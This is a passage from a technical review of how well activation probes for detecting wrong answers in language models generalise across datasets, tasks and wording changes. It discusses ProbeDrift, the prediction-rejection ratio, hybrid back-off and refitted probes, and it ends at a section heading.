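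Lu had four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths questions and questions about film actors eight times each. For each question, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer at random and asked the model whether each was correct. A pair stayed in the data only if the model was confident in both judgements. This gives four groups:

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
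|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

A probe that tracks correctness should score right answers the model rejected (B) above wrong answers it believed (C), and a probe that tracks belief should do the reverse. Lu first built a direction from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. When Lu transferred this direction from maths to films or from films to maths, it scored C above B for all four models, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

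Lu then estimated a separate direction for each variable from the average activations of the four groups:

$$W_{\text{belief}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\bigr],\qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\bigr]$$

Their sum is $\mu_A-\mu_D$, the contrast between right answers with high model confidence and wrong answers with low model confidence. Ordinary training data consists mostly of these two groups, so a probe can do well on it using either direction.

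In the new domain, the belief direction predicted the model's judgement in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. Even on new questions from its own domain, it beat chance only for Llama on maths. The difference between the two directions remained after adjusting for answer length and probability. Lu found the same pattern on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

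Lu's test covers only confident judgements and does not show how often groups B and C occur in ordinary use. It also uses simple differences between averages, and a more flexible probe might detect correctness where these do not. Gulati and Wunder's results suggest this, because their probes usually beat the self-judgement score on the benchmark they were trained on. That would be hard for a probe that detected only the model's belief, unless it measured that belief more accurately than the self-judgement score does.

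On another benchmark, however, the same probes usually performed worse than it. One explanation that fits both studies is that the belief component carries over to new problems and much of the rest does not. The results for Campos and colleagues' value probe also fit this explanation. That probe learns which verdict the activations encode, which is the model's belief about the program, and on Qwen it held up better than the ordinary probe when tested on a new language.

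If that is right, a probe on unfamiliar problems is least useful for detecting the errors that matter most to a user, the model's confident wrong answers. Checking for this weakness requires graded answers to the new problems, including enough cases where the model's judgement was wrong.

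## Probes tested at five distances from their training data

The experiments on maths and code each tested probes on one or two changes of data, such as from GSM8K to MATH or from Python to Java. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used five settings, each meant to be further from a probe's training data than the last. Their test framework, ProbeDrift, covers question answering and summarisation but not mathematics. They trained more than 2,000 probes, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as the main models.

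Each probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training answers, and only their source changed. For a test set with short answers, the sources were:

| Setting | Training answers |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 from the dataset used for testing |
| Mix without it | 200 from each of nine other datasets, covering both tasks |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions with long answers |
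| Several datasets, other task | 600 from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, other task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of summaries of chat conversations |

The three short-answer test sets are SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (questions about a passage), and their answers average two words. Three more test sets have answers that average between 21 and 54 words: PubMedQA (questions about medical research), XSum and CNN/DailyMail (both news summaries).

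### The prediction-rejection ratio

A summary is rarely simply right or wrong, so Stacey and colleagues label most answers with AlignScore, a model that scores an answer's agreement with a reference from 0 to 1. Because AUROC requires binary labels, they report the prediction-rejection ratio, which also works with graded scores.

To calculate it, one discards answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. The mean of these averages, $A$, is the area under the rejection curve. The ratio shows how far a score gets from random discarding towards perfect discarding:

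$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose three of five answers are right, and discarding them by score removes them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The share of right answers among those left goes from 60% to 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 80.3%. Discarding both wrong answers first would average 87%, and random discarding 60%. The score therefore gains 20.3 points over random discarding out of a possible 27, a ratio of 0.75. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) explains that a negative ratio means the score tends to assign more uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones.

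If the curve instead showed the share of errors caught, as in Gulati and Wunder's formula, the ratio would be exactly $2\times\mathrm{AUROC}-1$. The five answers have an AUROC of 5/6, which would give 0.67. The two versions differ because averaging the quality of the remaining answers gives more weight to the most confident ones. A ratio of 0.6 corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.8, and a ratio of 0.2 to an AUROC of 0.6. Ratios from different papers may not be comparable, since some papers, including *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), use only the first half of the curve. Like AUROC, the ratio does not measure calibration.

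### Short answers and the sequence-probability baseline

The most robust probe in ProbeDrift was also one of the oldest designs, a small neural network called SAPLMA. Here it reads the activations of the solver's middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Stacey and colleagues compared it with sequence probability, the probability that the model gave to its whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

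$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},x)$$

This score has no trained weights, so it is the same in every setting. The table gives average ratios over the three short-answer test sets.

| Model and score | Same dataset | Mix without it | One dataset, same task | Several, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
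| Llama, last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Llama, average of seven probes | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Llama, sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Llama probe beat a score that needs no labels by 0.06 when it was trained on 1,800 labelled answers from the same dataset as the test questions. It fell behind that score in every other setting. The Gemma probe was behind even on the dataset it was trained on. Gulati and Wunder's self-judgement score and Campos and colleagues' confidence score showed much the same pattern on maths and code.

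On SciQ, with training data from the other task, the last-layer probe's ratio was −0.33 in a single run but averaged −0.02 over five runs with different random seeds. Its negative ratios therefore don't show that it reliably ranks answers backwards.

Sequence probability is an unusually strong baseline for answers of two words. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) found it hard to beat on short outputs and noted that many studies leave it out. In the paper's tests, the ratio for sequence probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210 characters. The longer outputs came largely from different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. But a long answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is a weaker indicator of whether the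 content is right.

The baseline, sequence probability, is also weaker on maths. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) measured a ratio of 0.38 for sequence probability on Llama's GSM8K answers and 0.60 for a SAPLMA probe trained on GSM8K. ProbeDrift's short-answer results therefore don't imply that someone checking GSM8K answers should stop using the probe.

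### Why the ratio does not fall steadily

Stacey and colleagues order the settings from nearest to furthest, but the middle-layer probe did worse after training on one dataset from the same task (0.26) than on several datasets from another task (0.35). This could be noise, since the main results come from a single run. Over five runs on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, the probe's average ratio in the other-task setting had a standard deviation of 0.05. The single run gave 0.30 there, above the five-run average of 0.22.

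Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma shows the same dip, from 0.30 to 0.11. Llama's dip also gets larger when GPT-5 grades the test answers instead of AlignScore, with averages of 0.48 and 0.31. The results for each test set, graded by AlignScore, suggest another cause:

| Test set (Llama, middle-layer probe) | Same dataset | Mix without it | One dataset, same task | Several, other task | One dataset, other task |
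|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Probe performance on TriviaQA falls steadily with distance, and the dip comes from CoQA and SciQ. The "same task" training set here is MedQUAD, whose long medical answers have little in common with two-word answers about a passage. CoQA, like a summarisation task, supplies the text that contains the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues, whose models and methods Stacey and colleagues reuse, also treat SciQ as reading comprehension. A probe trained on summaries may therefore have seen activations closer to those on CoQA and SciQ than a probe trained on MedQUAD has, even though summarisation is labelled a different task. Nobody has tested this explanation.

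The settings also differ in variety. The mix draws on nine datasets and the same-task setting draws on one, so the drop from 0.46 to 0.26 combines a change of source with a loss of variety. A setting with several question-answering datasets and no summaries would help to separate the two, but ProbeDrift doesn't include one. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings combine changes in diversity, answer length, domain and difficulty, so the five columns are better read as five different shifts than as points on a scale.

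A more direct measure of distance compares the probes themselves. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes to tell true from false statements in several domains, and honest from dishonest answers. For each pair of datasets they compared the old probe's weights $w_{\text{old}}$ with the weights $w_{\text{new}}$ of a probe trained on the new data, whose activations have covariance $\Sigma$:

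$$\frac{w_{\text{old}}^{\top}\Sigma\,w_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{w_{\text{old}}^{\top}\Sigma\,w_{\text{old}}}\;\sqrt{w_{\text{new}}^{\top}\Sigma\,w_{\text{new}}}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between the two probes equals the correlation between their raw scores on the new data. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in the old probe's AUROC. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. It gives equal weight to all directions, including those in which the activations hardly vary.

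The result is less surprising in terms of correlation, since a frozen probe ranks new answers well if its scores agree with those of a probe refitted on the new data. A user can't check this in advance, because refitting requires labels from the new data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the straight line mathematically and show that a single line fits all datasets only if probes can separate the two classes almost perfectly, which correctness probes seldom can. A probe with an AUROC of 0.86 on its own benchmark has a correlation of 1 with itself but still scores only 0.86, so each benchmark would need its own line.

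### Long answers

On the three long-answer test sets, Llama's middle-layer probe had a ratio of 0.32 when trained on the same dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 in the other four settings. Gemma's probe also had a ratio of 0.32 when trained on the same dataset, and between −0.05 and 0.10 in the other settings. Sequence probability did not help, with ratios of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, and methods that compare several sampled answers averaged at most 0.10. Probes trained on the same dataset therefore still find a signal in long answers, though a weaker one than in short answers.

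Part of this collapse comes from the labels. When GPT-5 graded both the training and the test answers on PubMedQA, Llama's probe reached 0.69 after training on that dataset, 0.31 after training on the mix and 0.46 after training on summaries. When AlignScore graded both, the figures were 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19. A probe trained on GPT-5's grades but tested against AlignScore's got −0.08 even on its own dataset, so the two graders measure different things. This may be partly because Llama sometimes answers PubMedQA questions with a bare yes or no, which AlignScore grades low.

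Neither grader is reliable for long text. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers by hand, with 50 usable pairs for each of three datasets. On a scale from 0 (no agreement with the researcher) to 1 (full agreement), GPT-5 scored 0.80 on SciQ, 0.94 on TriviaQA and only 0.52 on XSum. AlignScore scored 0.84, 0.84 and 0.32. With so few pairs, the XSum figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that some of the probes' apparent mistakes on summaries are grading errors. Maths answers that are a single number largely avoid this problem, but proofs don't.

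### Design choices that matter only after a move

A developer who tests a probe only on its own dataset would have little reason to care which layer it reads. Stacey and colleagues show that the choice matters much more on other data. These ratios are averages over six models and three test sets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA):

| Activations used | Same dataset | Mix without it | Several, other task |
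|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Moving the probe from the middle layer to the last lowers its score by 0.04 on the same dataset and 0.15 on another task. Reading only the last token instead of averaging over tokens lowers it by 0.02 and 0.12, respectively. The last layer's activations feed directly into the choice of the next word, so a probe there may depend more on the wording and format of its training answers. Averaging over tokens may also reduce that dependence. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them.

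These results cast some doubt on how probes for maths have been designed. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the choice of layer hardly mattered for LiLaVe, but they tested it on answers like its training data, where ProbeDrift also shows only small differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' probes for reasoning models use the last layer at a single token. In ProbeDrift, each of those choices did worse on another task than the middle layer averaged over the answer. But the middle layer isn't always safest. Qwen2.5 3B did better with later layers, and in *DECK* the probe at layer 16 was one of the two that failed on new questions.

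The probe's architecture made less difference. Networks with two to five layers had nearly the same ratios, as did a linear probe trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. A linear probe fitted by solving directly for the best weights did much worse, at 0.39 on the same dataset and 0.05 on another task. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and there were only 1,800 training answers, so a direct solution can match every training label exactly, including any errors in the labels. For Llama, quadrupling the training data raised the middle-layer probe's ratio on another task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

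The choice of grader for the training labels had a modest effect on short answers. When GPT-5 graded the test answers on SciQ and TriviaQA, a Llama probe trained on AlignScore labels had ratios of 0.74 on the same dataset, 0.61 after training on the mix and 0.51 on the other task. Training on GPT-5's labels raised these to 0.86, 0.72 and 0.55. Some of that gain comes from using the same grader for training and testing. When AlignScore graded the test answers, training on GPT-5's labels instead of AlignScore's lowered the same-dataset ratio from 0.69 to 0.66 but slightly raised the other two, from 0.52 to 0.56 and from 0.35 to 0.36. This is weak evidence that the probe learns something more general from GPT-5's labels.

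### Hybrid back-off

Since the probe is better near its training data and sequence probability is better elsewhere, Stacey and colleagues combine them in a method they call hybrid back-off. For each new answer, they measure how far its activations $h$ lie from the centre $\mu$ of the training activations, allowing for how much those vary in each direction:

$$d=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

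Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training activations. They rank this distance among the training answers' own distances and scale the rank to a number $R$ between 0 and 1. Sequence probability then gets the weight

$$W=\min\left(1,\;R+\tfrac12\right)$$

and the probe gets $1-W$. An answer at the very centre of the training data gives the two scores equal weight. At $R=0.2$ the probe's weight is 0.3, and beyond the median training distance it is zero. Even if the new answers come from the training distribution, the probe therefore has no say in about half of them, and its average weight is only one-eighth.

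| Short answers | Same dataset | Mix without it | Other three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hybrid back-off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama, sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, hybrid back-off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The method makes large gains over the probe alone, up to 0.31 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma. It improves on sequence probability in the same-dataset setting, has inconsistent results in the mix setting, and is identical to sequence probability in the other three. It is still useful to someone who doesn't know which setting applies. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of the method. Without SciQ, Llama's gain over sequence probability in the mix setting shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02.

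The method depends on a good fallback score. For long answers on the same dataset, it lowered Llama's ratio from 0.32 with the probe to 0.20. On GSM-Symbolic's P2 problems, Llama's token probabilities lost more AUROC than LiLaVe did, so falling back on them would probably have made the ranking worse.

Distance is also an imperfect warning sign. On problems like those in MATH-Perturb, a wrong answer reached by a familiar method may lie close to the training data, so the weights would hardly change. Finally, the method averages ranks over the whole test set, so it can't score a single answer as it arrives unless the user keeps a reference set to rank it against.

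### Why published claims conflict

Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on probes published since 2024. Three tested no shift between training and test data. Six tested only one of three kinds of shift: training on a mix of datasets that excludes the test set, on a single dataset of the same task, or on data from other tasks. None tested all three. Seven papers reported a method that on average beat every baseline under shift, but none of the seven included both a score based on token probabilities and a probe on a middle layer. The one paper that included both did not report a method that beat every baseline.

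Vazhentsev and colleagues, one of the seven, reported strong generalisation for methods that combine sequence probability with a probe based on distances in activation space, but tested them only by leaving one dataset out of a mix. In that test, their best method scored 0.64 on SciQ, compared with 0.58 for sequence probability. In ProbeDrift, the same method averaged 0.47 on Llama's short answers after training on the mix, which was below sequence probability. Its averages in the three remaining settings were between −0.08 and 0.24.

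Vazhentsev and colleagues' SAPLMA baseline was also much weaker than the one in Stacey and colleagues' ProbeDrift. After training on a mix that excluded SciQ, it scored 0.09 on SciQ, compared with 0.57 in ProbeDrift. The choice of layer may explain part of the gap. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe their baseline as a middle-layer probe, but Stacey and colleagues list that paper among those that used the last layer, and the last-layer probe in ProbeDrift averaged 0.08 over five runs. The layer can't explain everything, because the two papers' SciQ results also differ when the probe trains on SciQ itself (0.39 and 0.63 respectively). A new method looks far more robust when compared with a baseline of 0.09 instead of 0.57.

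Broad tests of probes still disagree on some points. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They too found that probes on raw activations do well on their own dataset but lose much of that lead on others, and that labels from a language-model judge work best. But they found that larger probes generally transfer worse, whereas ProbeDrift showed little effect of size. They also found that compact inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, transfer relatively well, whereas token probabilities did poorly as a probe's only input in ProbeDrift. This second difference may arise because Srey and colleagues moved probes between formats that all have short answers in this comparison, while ProbeDrift's largest shifts are between summaries and two-word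 answers, where token probabilities mean different things. In a separate test, they applied probes trained on the seven datasets to single claims from long texts. The best of these probes did about as well overall as the best untrained scores, and some probes were close to chance on some topics.

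## Whether the signal disappears or changes form

A frozen probe may fail on new problems because the activations no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, or because they separate them along a different direction. Comparing the frozen probe with one retrained on the new problems helps to tell which. If only the direction has changed, grading some new answers and retraining the probe on them should help. Otherwise, the user needs a different kind of score.

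### What refitting can show

Suppose that the activations for right and wrong answers form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, and that their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart along the direction that separates them best. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{refitted}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. The number $\rho$ measures how well the frozen probe's weights agree with the best weights for the new data. It is a version of the Mahalanobis cosine similarity that Ying and colleagues used: 1 if the direction is the same, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and negative if the frozen probe ranks answers backwards.

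Suppose that $d$ was 1.5 on the old data, which gives an AUROC of 0.86, and that the frozen probe scores 0.70 on the new data. Either of two changes could explain this drop. If the clouds have moved closer together, to $d=0.75$, with the direction unchanged, a refitted probe would also score 0.70. If instead the clouds are as far apart as before but the direction has turned by 60 degrees, so that $\rho=0.5$, a refitted probe would score 0.86.

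The formula gives a $\rho$ of about 0.22 for Llama in Gulati and Wunder's results on MATH, where the GSM8K probe scored 0.595 and a refitted probe scored 0.865. For Gemma, the same two probes scored 0.808 and 0.914, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.64. These figures are rough because real activations don't form the neat clouds the formula assumes, and a refitted probe never finds quite the best weights.

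A refitted probe that ranks unseen answers well is good evidence that the signal is there. Poor ranking is weaker evidence that the signal is absent, because the probe may have had too few graded answers to train on or used the wrong layer, or the new problems may cover a narrower range of difficulty.

### New probes for altered statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used refitting to test whether the separation survives changes of wording. Their probes judge statements, not answers that the model wrote. The model reads a simple factual claim, or an exam question followed by one of its options, and the probe predicts from the last token's activations whether it is true. They altered the statements in five ways:

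- one to five random typing errors
- stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true
- the inverted word order of Yoda, a *Star Wars* character
- machine translation into French or Spanish

For each altered version they trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way.

They then compared each version's AUROC with its average perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For a statement of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$,

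$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Haller and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how much a statement differs from the model's original training text. They checked this on OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and found that versions of a statement with higher perplexity contained rarer sequences of words.

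On the unaltered statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98 across four datasets. The highest were on True-False, a set of simple facts about cities, animals and the like. AUROC then fell as perplexity rose, with these slopes:

| Dataset | Neural network probe | Linear probe | Self-judgement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 | −0.42 | −1.25 |
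| OpenBookQA (school science) | −0.77 | −0.87 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.76 | −1.89 | −1.95 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and theirs reach −5.30 for the 70B Llama on MMLU. The slopes must be on some other scale, so they are useful only for comparison. Even the steep MMLU slope may depend a lot on the choice of topics. The 11 topics include three school history topics with questions of more than 200 words, and these topics had some of the steepest slopes.

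A frozen probe could fail on misspelt statements because its weights no longer fit. Haller and colleagues refitted the probes on misspelt statements and AUROC still fell, so they attribute the drop to the activations and argue that the representation itself is brittle. The self-judgement score, which has no fitted weights, also fell.

Haller and colleagues also checked whether the decline came only from facts that the model didn't know. They repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly in the ordinary benchmark. AUROC was higher on these questions throughout, but it declined at least as fast. The neural network probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. They conclude that getting a benchmark question right doesn't imply a robust representation of the fact. However, they selected the questions by Llama's answers to the original wording, so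 Llama may still have got many of the altered versions wrong. In those cases it had lost the fact or failed to understand the question, and the probe had no knowledge to detect.

Negation, however, left the refitted probes' AUROC unchanged, although Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that frozen probes fail on negated statements. The information therefore survives negation, but in a form that frozen probes can't detect. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other changes did. This weakens the case that unfamiliar text causes the drop, unless machine-translation errors changed the meaning of some statements.

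The probes' design leaves some doubt about how much information was lost. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones, so a signal that had moved to another layer would count as lost. They also used the same training recipe for every model. In seven of the eight results for linear probes on Gemma 3 models, both the slope and its standard error are 0.00, which suggests that those probes never learned anything.

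The probe had little signal to lose in mathematics. Llama's probe started at 0.70 on MMLU's elementary mathematics, 0.59 on high-school mathematics and 0.52 on college mathematics. The model was given a proposed answer and processed it without working through the problem, so these figures are weak evidence of how probes perform on finished solutions.

### Refitting on each dataset

Stacey and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion with ProbeDrift. They used partial least squares to compress Llama's activations into the two directions that best predicted the quality of the training answers, then used these directions to predict the quality of the test answers. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation.

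| Tested on | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on a mix without it | Fitted on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The first column shows the refitted case, which is clearly positive on all three datasets. The directions fitted on summaries had a correlation of 0.55 on their own training answers, so the summaries also contained a signal, but it was of no use on PubMedQA. Stacey and colleagues conclude that when the data changes, the information remains but its relation to the activations changes.

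This is compatible with Haller and colleagues' result, because Stacey and colleagues moved between datasets of ordinary, well-formed text, where Haller and colleagues would also expect a refitted probe to work. Refitted probes did work on ordinary datasets, and they worked less well on garbled statements than on clean ones. The correlation of 0.35 on PubMedQA may reflect a weaker signal than on SciQ, but the two datasets also differ in difficulty, answer length and grader reliability.

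The two experiments also differ in what they label, which is the truth of a statement in one and the correctness of a model's answer in the other. A true statement is still labeled true when a typing error makes it unintelligible, but a probe can no longer tell that it is true. If the same error leads a model to misread a question and answer it wrongly, the answer is labeled wrong, and the model's activations may still show signs of a problem. A correctness probe could therefore keep working under noise that makes a probe for true statements fail.

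### Medical questions in four styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) directly compare the effects of new wording and a new dataset in medicine. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote every pair in textbook prose and in three other styles. For example, a question about the causes of right-sided heart failure was written as a worried relative's question, in a clinician's shorthand ("Most common etiology R-sided HF?") and in internet slang ending in "lol".

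Four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters read each pair and a request to say whether the answer was medically correct. A logistic regression on the activations at the end of that prompt predicted the truth. Mishra and colleagues trained it on 400 of the questions and tested it on the other 100. They trained probes on each style separately as well, which provides the refitted comparison. These are average AUROCs over the four models:

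| Style of the test questions | Perplexity | Probe trained on textbook style | Probe trained on the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Slang | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical shorthand | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

The signal partly changes form and partly disappears, in proportions that depend on the writing style. In the patient's wording, the signal is as strong as in textbook prose, and the frozen probe's entire loss comes from weights that no longer fit. In clinical shorthand, the frozen probe loses 0.149, and refitting it on shorthand recovers only 0.053 of that, leaving a loss of 0.096. Across the three styles, the frozen probe loses 0.095 on average, and refitting recovers about half. The exact split is uncertain because there are only 100 test questions.

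Mishra and colleagues argue that the modest loss limits Haller and colleagues' claim, because slang and shorthand raise perplexity far more than a typing error would. But the refitted probes in the last column also do worse on the two high-perplexity styles, so the medical results look like a milder version of the same decline. Some of the decline may simply be due to shorthand leaving out words that the model could have used.

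The frozen textbook probe's score fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. It fell by only 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties within MedQA. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a new set of questions matters more than a new style, but the way they chose layers favoured the style tests. For each style they used whichever layer did best on the test questions, whereas for the new exams they kept the layer that did best on textbook MedQA. When they chose the layer using textbook questions alone, the average loss from a new style rose to 0.160, between the losses on MMLU and MedMCQA.

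Mishra and colleagues looked for the cause of the MedMCQA failure by rewriting 100 of its questions. Turning the terse questions into MedQA-style case descriptions without changing the answers made no difference (0.559). When Sonnet rewrote the answers as well, the frozen probe reached 0.727. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong options are constructed. The rise to 0.727 would also be expected if the probe had partly learned how Sonnet writes right and wrong answers.

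Mishra and colleagues report that a probe trained on MedMCQA reaches an AUROC of 0.766 there. That probe used the fully rewritten questions, so its score should be compared with the frozen probe's 0.727 on the same set, not with 0.561. They give no refitted score for the original questions, but indirect evidence suggests that the activations on those questions contain a usable signal. A probe trained on them scored 0.670 on MMLU's medical questions, the same as a probe trained on MedQA when each could use its best layer. The MedQA probe's near-failure on MedMCQA is therefore unlikely to mean that the signal is absent.

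On 84 patients' questions from an internet forum, the frozen probe's results depended on the model. It scored 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models. On Qwen and Llama, the self-judgement score ranked answers about as well as the probe, and its performance fell less when the style changed.

The probes were poorly calibrated even where they still ranked answers well. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.341 across all models and styles, and was still 0.135 after Mishra and colleagues rescaled the scores with labelled answers. Exactly half of the answers in every test set are right, so a change in base accuracy can't explain the error. A more likely cause is overconfidence from fitting thousands of weights to only 800 training items.

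### Noise in the question

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested how typing errors in GSM8K questions affect a model that writes its own answers. Their main model, LLaDA 8B, is a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in its positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Swapping characters in the questions lowered its accuracy from 56% to 37%. Its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982, while the AUROC of that confidence fell from 0.666 to 0.575.

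Yadav and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to one layer's activations, averaged over the answer. They used 200 graded questions, each in a clean and a swapped-character version, and applied the probe unchanged to other kinds and amounts of noise.

| Noise in the GSM8K questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped characters, severity 0.05 | 0.627 | 0.766 |
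| Swapped characters, severity 0.10 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
| Swapped characters, severity 0.15 (used in training) | 0.575 | 0.720 |
| Swapped characters, severity 0.30 | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| Wrong keys | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| Inserted characters | 0.652 | 0.759 |
| Deleted words | 0.589 | 0.624 |

Probes refitted at severities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 had AUROCs 0.139, 0.096 and 0.093 higher than the model's confidence. The frozen probe's gains were 0.138, 0.133 and 0.069. With 400 test questions, the differences between the refitted and frozen probes are within the noise, so there is no sign that the probe's direction changes as errors accumulate. The exception is deleted words, which can remove a fact that the solution needs.

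On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the frozen GSM8K probe improved on the model's confidence by only 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero. A refitted probe improved on it by 0.105. With the same model and probe design, the direction was therefore stable across typing errors but changed with the task. This fits the reading that Haller and Stacey were answering separate questions.

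However, the frozen probe had seen swapped characters in training, so this test is easier than moving from clean text to noisy text. Yadav and colleagues don't report a probe fitted only on clean questions. A probe fitted only on noisy questions scored 0.665 instead of 0.720. Across four new draws of the noise, its gain on GSM8K averaged 0.073 and was positive in three.

For comparison, a probe refitted on Llama 3 8B, which writes from left to right, scored about 0.757 on clean questions and 0.721 on noisy ones, so little of the signal had disappeared. On LLaDA, however, another simple classifier could use the activations to tell clean questions from noisy ones almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99. Activations can evidently move a long way without any change in the direction that matters for correctness. This is another reason to distrust distance from the training data as a warning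 sign.

Refitting does not reliably solve the problem either. Yadav and colleagues fitted new probes on eleven benchmarks, and the probes beat the model's own confidence on test questions in only five. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, the new probe lowered AUROC by 0.070. The signal may be missing on the other six benchmarks, or 200 graded examples may be too few to find it among thousands of activations.

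### Transfer that works in only one direction

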